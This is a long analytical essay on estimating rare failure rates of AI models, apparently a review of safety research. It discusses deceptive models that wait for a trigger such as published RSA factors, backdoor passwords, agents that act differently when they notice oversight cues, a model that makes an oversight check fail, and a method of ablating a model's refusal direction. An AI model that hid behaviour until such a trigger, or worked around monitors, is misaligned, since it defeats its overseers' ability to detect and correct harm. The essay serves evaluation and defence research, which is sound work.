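A model could have chosen the factors of RSA-896 as its trigger. On 18 September, a random guess of the right length had about a 5 × 10⁻¹³⁵ chance of being one of them. Once Weis had posted both factors on a web page, anyone could copy them and test the model with a single prompt. If the model had been released at the start of September, its trigger would have become available in less than three weeks, so a trigger of this type can be practically impossible to guess and still arrive soon.

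On 1 December 2026 the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that it was about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the standard method. The site attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough. A factor of 35 billion is about 35 doublings, so if the computing power available for factoring doubled every year, RSA-2048 would be factored in about 2061. A better algorithm or a large quantum computer could bring the date forward.

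AI systems are already improving the methods for attacking RSA keys. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the agents found two ways to reduce the cost of attacking older 1,024-bit keys, while 2,048-bit keys remain secure. At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, Paganini (2026) found no public evidence for it.

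On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms in the statement, and they are withholding their methods. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the findings do not include a break of RSA-2048.

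These discoveries partly support and partly weaken Matolcsi's argument. A model that can find new weaknesses in cryptography may be better than its developers at predicting which puzzle somebody will solve next, and so at choosing a trigger. But if AI companies are often the first to solve such puzzles, seeing a solution is weaker evidence that the model has been deployed. Weis worked for a company that could have tested its models on the factors of RSA-896 before anyone else saw them.

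Developers can also act after a solution becomes public. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* points out that overseers who check a system's proposed actions during deployment can use the factors in those checks as soon as the factors appear. They could then catch a model that simply turns harmful at that moment. The essay's greater concern is a model that has already taken an innocent-looking action that makes the check fail.

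### Knowing as much as the model

In the Alignment Research Center's essay on tail risk, Mark Xu concedes that a red team may be unable to synthesise some future inputs, and he gives two examples. One is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts somebody will solve, and the other comes from a forecast based on "arcane sociological principles".

Xu replies that the estimate should include all the information the model has about its future inputs. Suppose the model assigns a 20% chance to the factors of RSA-2048 appearing while it is in use. An estimate based on random guesses puts the probability of catastrophe at around 10⁻³⁰⁸. An estimate that used the model's own probability would put it at around 20%, and no sensible developer would release the model.

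To explain how an estimator might get this information, Xu imagines a model that misbehaves whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle. The puzzle has many clauses, and a random answer satisfies each one with probability 7/8. With 1,000 independent clauses, a random answer solves the puzzle with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. This is a reasonable estimate for a random puzzle, even though calculating the true probability is probably infeasible.

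The estimate could be badly wrong if training selected a puzzle with many solutions. But Xu argues that in that case, the training process contained information about how it selected the puzzle, and developers have enough compute to run training. He hopes to build a parallel process that starts by treating the model as random and gradually incorporates all the information that went into producing it.

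Matolcsi questions what it means for a model to "know" a probability. ARC researchers sometimes used the word for a probability that training had built into the model's weights, whether or not the model ever reasoned about it. Matolcsi tried hard to understand this idea during his year at ARC and says he still can't explain it.

A simpler interpretation is that a deceptive model, when it makes its plan, has a rough estimate of how likely its signal is to appear. Matolcsi agrees that extracting this number would be great, but the developer would have to get it from a model that would conceal it. ARC had already named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* and illustrated it with the example of a diamond in a vault.

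Xu also says that low probability estimation and eliciting latent knowledge are closely related, and hopes that progress on one will help with the other. Matolcsi takes the connection to mean that the Alignment Research Center faces its original difficulty again. The center had presented low probability estimation as more straightforward because it concerns a mathematically well-defined quantity, whereas eliciting latent knowledge involves informal concepts such as "diamond". Much of that advantage disappears if the estimate depends on the model's private beliefs.

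Matolcsi adds that the relevant information is in the single episode in which the model makes its plan. He doesn't see how tracking a whole distribution of inputs through the network would help. A developer who could read the model's forecast of when the factors will appear could presumably also read that the model was waiting for them, and would hardly need the probability.

Xu's reply therefore identifies what a good estimate would have to contain, but not how to obtain it. Matolcsi's objection doesn't prove that no way exists. If researchers learned to elicit a model's hidden knowledge by some other means, the RSA trigger would no longer be a special difficulty.

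### Triggers that no model planned

Much of this argument assumes a model that can plan, but a person can also choose a trigger. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton describes an attacker who tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally except on a secret trigger, such as a password. A random guess has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ of matching a case-sensitive password of 32 random letters and digits, but the attacker knows the password and can use it on the day the model is released.

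The objection is much weaker for triggers that arise by accident, because nothing steers them towards inputs that the tests lack. If a model fails whenever a text mentions a certain chemical, a generator trained on ordinary writing will probably mention that chemical eventually. More samples, a better estimator or a wider distribution could all help.

Developers fix the failures they find, so the accidental triggers that remain after testing tend to be improbable under the test distribution. But most of them will be improbable in deployment too, since nothing has selected for triggers that are common there. A string of random characters that never appears in testing will probably never appear in use.

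The exceptions are accidental triggers that involve something new. A model might mishandle a file format or a drug name that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Such a trigger may have been as improbable under the test distribution as a long password, but it could appear in thousands of inputs a day once the format or drug came into use.

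## The case for measured failure rates when deployment resembles testing

Many harmful answers require neither a secret trigger nor a new kind of input. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that a newly trained language model often gives such answers, and that developers then make them improbable with further training and filters. The developer knows what kinds of request cause the harm, but not how often those requests will still produce harmful answers when the model answers billions of queries.

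The statistical view has a strong case for failures like these. Logs from earlier models, or a trial release to a small group of users, can supply test queries similar to those in deployment. Developers can also check their forecasts against real traffic, which they can't do for the 2032 model until 2032. If a developer predicts one harmful answer per million queries, a few weeks of traffic will show whether that was right, as long as something detects the harmful answers.

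### How close a query comes to causing harm

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the harmful behaviour:

p(x) = P( B(o) = 1 ), with o drawn from the model's answers to x,

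where B returns 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Two queries may both pass a single test although one has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the other 10⁻⁹. A developer who knows these numbers can see how close a clean test came to failing.

The team, mostly from Anthropic, used elicitation probabilities to forecast what would happen over n deployment queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them, which roughly measures the best attack anyone will try. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

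1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In their data, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

### Extrapolating to the worst query

The more queries a model receives, the higher the worst-query risk tends to be. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes how such maxima grow. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, fits language models once they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

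ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p. Far enough into the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

One query in n exceeds the score at which this share equals 1/n. Substituting −ln n for the left-hand side gives

ψ ≈ −(ln n + b)/a,

so the score of the worst query rises in a straight line with ln n. The developer fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

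For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by ten then shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the scores follow the line, each further factor of ten shrinks the remaining exponent by a third.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
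| 100 | 0.0001% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no harmful answers would expect a deployment of a million queries to include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a model's training error to the computing power used to train it. They did not derive it from how language models work, so the main reason to trust it is how well its forecasts performed.

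### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question, meant to draw out the answer. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The largest forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as the test.

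The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and those from 900 queries to 90,000 did so 86% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Fitting only ten points makes a forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

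A developer would rather overestimate a risk than underestimate it. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate in a single run of the model. Real users, however, would accept the same content in any wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of information. In cases where no test query had more than a 50% chance of eliciting that information but some deployment query did, the forecasts predicted that such a deployment query would occur 75% of the time.

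The researchers also tried a setting with no attacker. Claude wrote roughly 100,000 *system prompts*, the instructions a business uses to set up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. The researchers then gave the model being tested multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's choices on such questions may differ from what it would do in a real task.

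In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same pool. Jones and colleagues assume that the two distributions are equal and did not study what happens when they differ. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest that developers build test sets from earlier usage or run small beta tests. But a beta test can't anticipate changes over time. Attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and users may find new uses for it as its abilities grow. The researchers therefore also propose using the method during deployment, continually updating the forecast with recent queries.

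The extrapolation would also miss a trigger such as a secret password. If no test query contains the password, the ten highest scores all come from the model's ordinary behaviour, so the line fitted to them reflects only that behaviour.

### Measuring small probabilities with an unsafe model

To use this method on realistic answers, a developer needs the elicitation probability of each test query, and sampling thousands of answers per query takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling, drawing the answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

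To make the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal values on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model runs makes it refuse less often. The estimate of the original model's failure probability is then the average, over the sampled answers, of

(probability of the answer under the original model ÷ its probability under the unsafe version) × h,

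where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and those answers are on average 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000.

The unsafe version has to stay close to the original, because if it gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, most samples get very little weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the unsafe version write only the beginning of each answer, and search for the settings that give the most stable estimates.

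The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, where ordinary sampling would estimate zero about 95% of the time. But the developer needs access to the model's weights, and the AI judge that labels answers as harmful can make mistakes.

Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the interpretability company Goodfire, mix the predictions of the Qwen 3 4B model with those of an unsafe version that no longer refuses, in varying proportions. They measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, then extrapolate the trend to the original model. Among requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to identify the ones it would eventually answer. The method relies on the logarithm of the compliance rate changing linearly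 with the mixing proportion, which Pernice and Aranguri observed but warn may not hold elsewhere.

Dorman and colleagues suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues. Dorman's group tested such estimates in a setting far from deployed systems. They used a small model that writes children's stories, and the rare event was a story that was unusually hard to read.

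### What counts as the same distribution

Forecasts of this kind need test queries from the same distribution as deployment queries. The experiments on rewording show how demanding that is.

Angell and colleagues used another AI model, Grok-3, to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without adding tricks to get around refusals. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original request and 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher, for the worst rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone.

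Nobody could check an estimate of 10⁻¹² by ordinary sampling, but the effect also appears without importance sampling. In a test that sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% with the worst rewordings.

Two sets of queries can therefore cover the same topics in the same proportions and have very different failure rates. Suppose one wording of a request has a 10⁻⁷ chance of causing harm and another has a 10⁻³ chance. If 1% of test queries use the riskier wording, the measured failure rate is about one in 100,000. If 20% of deployment queries use it, perhaps because someone has recommended it online, the deployment rate is about 20 times higher. If no test queries use the riskier wording, the deployment rate is about 2,000 times the measured one.

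A random sample of real traffic reproduces the mix of wordings, at least for the period it comes from, while prompts written by researchers or another AI model may not. The mix also affects forecasts of worst-query risk. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the trend Jones and colleagues found may depend more on how the prompts in a dataset vary than on how the model's answers to one prompt vary. Jones and colleagues saw a sign of this in one comparison of two models that wrote attack queries. The worst-query risk rose faster with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's queries than with those of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

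Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict risk on unseen queries. They pooled all 7,725 rewordings and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the predicted chance that the worst of n deployment queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The predictions matched the simulated deployment well, but the random split made the evaluation and deployment sets very similar. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request landed in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500, so the evaluation set almost certainly included some wording of every request. The result is good evidence that a developer can forecast the risk from new wordings of known requests, but much weaker evidence about new requests.

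The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst query in the evaluation set, because F(τ) equals 1 for any threshold above that query's score. The Gumbel method can extrapolate past that point, but only by assuming that the tail keeps its shape.

### What a clean test can certify

Developers often have only a count of passes and failures. Kaur calculates how much a clean result can prove in that case, by comparing two possibilities. In one, the model's harm rate is p. In the other, it is a smaller rate rp, such as half of p. A clean result over n independent trials is likelier if the lower rate is correct, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

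Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1−r)).

The clean result multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by Λ. If the developer wants to reduce those odds to a fraction τ of what they were, p must be at least

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (n(1 − r)).

With 100,000 trials and both r and τ set to 0.5, p_min is 0.693 ÷ 50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. If the higher of the two rates is below this, 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds that the model has that rate. If the higher rate is one in a million, they would lower those odds by only about 5%. A test without a failure still puts an upper bound on the harm rate through the rule of three, but it can't distinguish between two rates that are both far below that bound.

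A rate of 1.4 in 100,000 amounts to 14,000 harmful answers in a billion queries of the tested kind. The boundary is even higher if the developer wants stronger evidence. Kaur derives τ from how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should set τ at 0.01. With 100,000 trials, p_min is then about 9 in 100,000.

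The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but test prompts often come in families that share a template or a topic. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25, the size that Angell and colleagues used, a correlation of 0.1 makes 100,000 prompts worth only about 29,000 independent ones. The boundary rises from 1.4 to about 4.7 in 100,000.

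Kaur uses the same calculation to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If the harm rate in question is 1%, a clean result on 458 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten. At that rate, a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, is stronger evidence than a single failure would be, though the single failure is stronger evidence at rates below about 1.3 in 1,000.

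Better attacks can help more than extra prompts. According to Kaur, if a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. Developers would have to measure these percentages by trying the campaign on models they already know to be unsafe or acceptable, and few report having done so.

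Elicitation probabilities can also get past the boundary, because they contain more information than passes and failures. From 1,000 tests that all pass, a developer can still learn that some queries came close to causing harm. This method requires the assumption about the shape of the tail, which a simple count does not need.

Kaur's separate requirement that the test inputs represent deployment still applies to both approaches. Without an assumption linking the two, a test with no failures puts no bound on the failure rate in deployment.

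### The operational profile

Software engineers call the mix of inputs that a program receives in a particular use its *operational profile*. The failure rate depends on this profile, so test cases can predict reliability in use only if they are statistically representative of the profile, as Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

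By 1993, some industrial projects had predicted software reliability from tests that resembled actual use, and later operation confirmed their predictions. This supports the statistical view. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how much more demanding the second environment was.

They were also pessimistic about how much testing could show even with the right profile. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, they calculated an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing it under actual operating conditions would take about 10 billion hours, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

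AI developers can more easily run a large number of trials. If a model takes ten seconds to answer a query, 1,000 copies can answer a million queries in under three hours. Checking the answers may take longer, a problem Butler and Finelli also raised for ordinary software. But large tests are still comparatively easy to run, so a poor match between test and deployment inputs limits an AI developer's conclusions more often than the number of trials does.

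With extra assumptions, engineers can adjust a result for a new profile. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its part of the program runs. The bound on the failure rate then changes by the factor

S = Σ (L_j / L) · (q′_j / q_j),

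where L_j / L is the share of the program's code in part j, q_j is how often that part runs in testing, and q′_j is how often it runs in the new use.

Bishop describes a small program with an opening section that always runs, followed by one of two branches, with all three parts the same length. If the tests use one branch 99% of the time and the other 1%, but real users split evenly between them, the bound becomes 17 times higher. Almost all of the increase comes from the rarely tested branch, which runs 50 times as often as it did in testing. If the tests had split evenly, the bound would have stayed the same for any mix of users, because less use of one branch would offset more use of the other.

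Developers can't apply this formula to a language model because nobody can identify the lines of code that handle a given kind of request. The arithmetic still shows how a rarely tested kind of input can dominate the risk after a change of use. If the tests had never run the second branch, q_j would be zero and the formula would give no bound.

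## How far a bound carries over when the inputs change

Bishop's formula compares how often each part of a program runs in testing and in use. A developer can make the same comparison with inputs instead of lines of code. Let D(x) be the probability of input x in testing, P(x) its probability in deployment, and F(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The failure probabilities are then

testing: p = Σ D(x) · F(x)
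deployment: p′ = Σ P(x) · F(x).

The model is the same in both lines, so only the weights differ. If D(x) is positive for every deployment input, the developer can rewrite the second line using the density ratio r(x) = P(x) / D(x):

p′ = Σ D(x) · r(x) · F(x).

A failure on input x therefore counts r(x) times as much in deployment as in testing.

### Three bounds on the deployment failure rate

Suppose no input is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in testing. Replacing every r(x) in the sum by κ can only make it larger, so

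p′ ≤ κ · p.

If p is 10⁻⁹ and κ is 10⁶, the model fails on at most one deployment input in a thousand. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure to show that p is that low. The deployment failure rate equals the bound if every failing input has the maximum ratio, κ, as in the trigger model.

The weakness of this bound is that κ depends on the single most extreme input, however rarely it occurs. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a whole family of bounds for predictors trained on one kind of data, such as book reviews, and applied to another, such as travel reviews. The bound with κ is one extreme of the family. Another member uses R, the average of r(x)² over test inputs:

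p′ ≤ √(R · p).

R is also the average of r(x) over deployment inputs, so an input with an enormous ratio adds little to R if it is rare in deployment. But this bound scales with the square root of p, so cutting p by a factor of 100 lowers the bound only by a factor of ten.

A third bound uses the *total variation distance* τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The model's failures can't be more than τ commoner in deployment than in testing, so

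p′ ≤ p + τ.

This bound needs no ratios and holds even for inputs that never occur in testing. But τ counts every difference between the distributions, including harmless ones, and it has to be smaller than the risk the developer is willing to accept.

The table compares the three bounds for p = 10⁻⁹. It assumes that the mix of inputs within each kind stays the same.

| Change from testing to deployment | Largest ratio | Average squared ratio | Total variation |
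|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions rise from 10% to 30% of inputs | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| One input in a million is of a kind that had a test probability of 10⁻¹⁵ | no bound | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Both | no bound | 10⁻³ | 0.2 |

The largest ratio works best for a broad, moderate change, and total variation for a small change of any severity. The average squared ratio is useful when the two occur together. A developer who knows which inputs have the extreme ratios can do better still by treating them separately:

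p′ ≤ κ · p + (share of deployment inputs with a ratio above κ).

With κ = 3, the third row's bound becomes 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶, or about one in a million.

Nobody can improve much on the bound from the average squared ratio without knowing which inputs fail. Mansour and colleagues show this by constructing a new input distribution. When p is 10⁻⁹ and R is 1,000, they make every failing input about a million times more common and every other input very slightly rarer. The failure rate rises to 0.9995 × 10⁻³, just under the bound of 10⁻³. An attacker who publishes a working trigger changes the deployment distribution in much the same way.

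All of these bounds require some knowledge of P. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, consider a hospital that wants to know how a prediction model built elsewhere will perform on its own patients. The hospital has patient records but no outcomes yet. The developer can estimate the density ratios by comparing those records with the original ones, then use the ratios to reweight the original results. The method assumes that the ratio has a finite upper limit. AI developers could do something similar with logs of recent user queries.

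### Inputs that testing never produces

If D(x) is zero, the density ratio is undefined. Every input in the new setting must therefore have had some chance of appearing in the old one, a requirement statisticians call *overlap* or *positivity*. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018), which uses the same family of bounds as Mansour and colleagues, states explicitly that the support of the target distribution must lie inside the support of the source.

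*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) gives an example from development economics. In an experiment in northern Uganda, cash grants raised the time recipients spent on vocational training by 337 hours. Reweighting the participants to match the wider region in age, education and other characteristics gave an estimated effect of 207 hours for the rest of northern Uganda. But everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant and passed a screening, and the region also contains people who would never have applied. Reweighting the applicants cannot show how a grant would affect those people, and neither can recording more facts about the applicants. The resulting error depends on the share of people left out and on how differently they respond.

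For failure probabilities, the developer at least knows that the untested inputs fail somewhere between never and always. Let u be the unsupported mass, and let c be the contribution to p′ from failures on the remaining inputs. Then

c ≤ p′ ≤ c + u.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) derives the same kind of interval for the related problem of using records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how well a new rule would do. It splits the answer into the part that the records determine and the rest. If the only assumption about the rest is that outcomes lie between two known limits, its contribution can be anywhere from its share times the lower limit to its share times the upper limit.

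More tests improve the estimate of c, but the interval still has width u. Suppose κ is 10⁶ on the tested inputs and u is 0.1%. If p is 10⁻⁹, the deployment failure rate is at most κp + u = 10⁻³ + 10⁻³ = 0.002. If we test a thousand times as much and find that p is at most 10⁻¹², the bound falls only to 0.001001.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, prove a matching result for AI agents that can notice signs of being tested or monitored, which they call oversight cues. If U is the set of cues that occur in deployment but never occurred in testing, the probability of a harmful event in deployment lies between c and c plus the share of deployment that has a cue in U. The result has three conditions:

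- The developer records the cue in every test.
- The developer knows how often each cue occurs in deployment.
- The agent's behaviour depends only on the cue and on its own random choices.

Suppose an agent causes harm in one run in 1,000 with an ordinary prompt. In deployment, 95% of runs use that prompt and the other 5% add a warning that the agent never saw in testing. The probability of harm in deployment is then between 0.095% and 5.095%. Zhao and colleagues show that, for any value in such an interval, they can construct an agent that behaves exactly as observed in every test and has that rate of harm in deployment.

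They also observed the effect of a new cue. In one experiment, a second model scored an agent's commands for risk, and a gate aborted the run if a score was too high. The researchers used runs in which the agent did not know about the gate to predict how often the gate would abort a run. When they told the agent about the gate in its prompt, the gate aborted 181 of 400 runs, more than they had predicted.

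A developer can narrow the interval by testing the missing kinds of input, or by having the system refuse them so that they no longer count as possible failures. Either way, the developer has to know which kinds are missing.

### Why a positive probability is not enough

A developer can easily satisfy the overlap condition formally. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* satisfies it for text with a bigram language model, which predicts each word from the one before. A uniform distribution over all strings also satisfies it, but the resulting density ratios make the bounds useless.

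A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000⁵⁰ possible strings of 50 tokens, or about 9 × 10²³⁴, so each has a probability of about 10⁻²³⁵ under a uniform distribution. Suppose that one of these strings, x, is a question that users ask all the time, and the developer wants to show that the model fails on it less than once in a thousand attempts. If the model fails on x with probability F(x), the question adds 10⁻²³⁵ · F(x) to the failure probability for the whole distribution. The developer can rule out an F(x) above 10⁻³ only if the estimate of that total is below about 10⁻²³⁸.

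That estimate also includes failures on every other string, nearly all of them gibberish. If the model is deterministic, it either always fails on a given string or never does, so a single failing string adds 10⁻²³⁵ to the estimate. An estimate below 10⁻²³⁸ would therefore prove that the model does not fail on any string of 50 tokens, which amounts to Strigini and Povyakalo's fault-freeness. By the rule of three, establishing this would take 3 × 10²³⁸ tests without a failure.

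The problem remains even when deployment is spread over many questions. If it consisted of 10⁶⁰ different, equally likely texts, each would have a density ratio of about 9 × 10¹⁷⁴.

Reweighting the test results would not help either. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate reweighting takes about e^K samples in a fairly general setting. Here K is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln r(x) over deployment inputs. If r(x) is the same for every deployment input, e^K equals r(x), so the developer would need about 10¹⁷⁵ random strings.

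*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a study of rare events, points out that e^K can be much smaller than R in less uniform cases. This happens because taking the logarithm reduces the influence of a few very large ratios. In the second row of the table above, R is about 1,000 but e^K is only about 1.00002, because the new kind of input makes up only a millionth of deployment and hardly affects an overall average. A good estimate of that average is therefore little reassurance if failures on the new inputs are catastrophic.

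A generator that imitates real traffic would produce far smaller ratios than the uniform distribution, but small differences per token multiply over a long text. Suppose each token of a deployment text is typically 10% more likely in deployment than under the generator. The ratio is then about 117 for a text of 50 tokens and 2.5 × 10⁴¹ for one of 1,000. Agents often process inputs much longer than 1,000 tokens.

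### Limits on any test that sees only outputs

The bounds so far apply to particular ways of using test results. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) asks how well any method could do if the evaluator sees only the model's outputs.

The setting has a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs. Triggers have probability ε in the evaluation and at least δ in deployment. The *loss gap* L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose developer seldom tests it in snow. For an owner in a snowy region, δ is close to 1.

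The evaluator draws m inputs from the evaluation distribution and then estimates the model's risk in deployment. The argument has three steps:

1. All m inputs miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m.
2. When they do, both models give the same results, so the evaluator must give the same estimate for both.
3. The true risks differ by at least δL, so this estimate cannot be close to both of them.

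It follows that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m.

With δ = 0.01 and L = 1, the minimum error is as follows.

| Test inputs (m) | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁹ | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 10 million | 0.0000001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 10 billion | practically 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.0025 |

If the trigger is one test input in a million, ten million tests bring the lower bound on the evaluator's error close to zero, but if the trigger has zero probability in testing, the bound stays at 0.0025 however many tests are run. The actual error can be larger than the bound. If the safe model's risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.01, an evaluator who has seen no trigger can do no better than guess 0.005, which is wrong by 0.005 in both cases.

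A bound near zero doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In the theorem, the evaluator is choosing between only two models, so one trigger in the test is enough to tell which one it is testing. A real developer who found the trigger could try to fix the model, but still wouldn't know how common the trigger would be in deployment.

A cleverer evaluator might choose each input in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava covers this case with a trigger based on a randomly chosen hash function, which gives every input a number between 0 and 1. The model misbehaves whenever the number is below ε. However the evaluator chooses the next input, its chance of being a trigger is exactly ε, so m queries find one with probability at most mε. The minimum error is

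(εL / 4) · (1 − mε).

For ε = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 queries, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the bound for random sampling in the table. It is small because a random hash is unrelated to what an input is about. Srivastava notes that the expected share of triggers is also exactly ε under any deployment distribution, so a trigger of this sort can be rare in testing and common in deployment only by luck. For a trigger to become common in deployment other than by luck, something must connect it to deployment, such as a date or a person who knows the trigger and uses it.

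Srivastava's last construction makes such a connection with a *trapdoor function*, which is easy to compute but can be reversed only by someone who holds a secret, the trapdoor. Each input to the model has two n-bit parts, a and b, and the model misbehaves when applying the function to b gives a. A random pair meets this condition with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so tests will almost never include a trigger. An attacker with the trapdoor can find a matching b for any a, so every deployment input can be a trigger. No evaluator with realistic computing power can distinguish the unsafe model from the safe one more than negligibly better than by guessing.

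This result fails if the evaluator can compute the function, because the evaluator could then pick any b, calculate the matching a and submit the pair. Srivastava therefore assumes that the function is hidden in the model's weights. The RSA-2048 trigger doesn't need that assumption, because knowing how to multiply doesn't help an evaluator find the factors.

These results are worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. The trapdoor result also depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions. A further theorem covers evaluators who can look inside the model, and its limit depends on how reliably they can recognise the trigger's internal effects.

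### Extra assumptions and what they cost

The interval from c to c + u is this wide because it covers every way the model could behave on untested inputs. Models usually behave with some regularity, and a developer who can assume a particular regularity can get a narrower interval.

One option is to assume smoothness. Khan and colleagues assume that if two inputs are a distance d apart, the expected outcomes differ by at most s · d, for some fixed slope s. Each tested input x₀ then limits the failure rate on an untested input x:

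F(x) ≤ F(x₀) + s · d(x, x₀).

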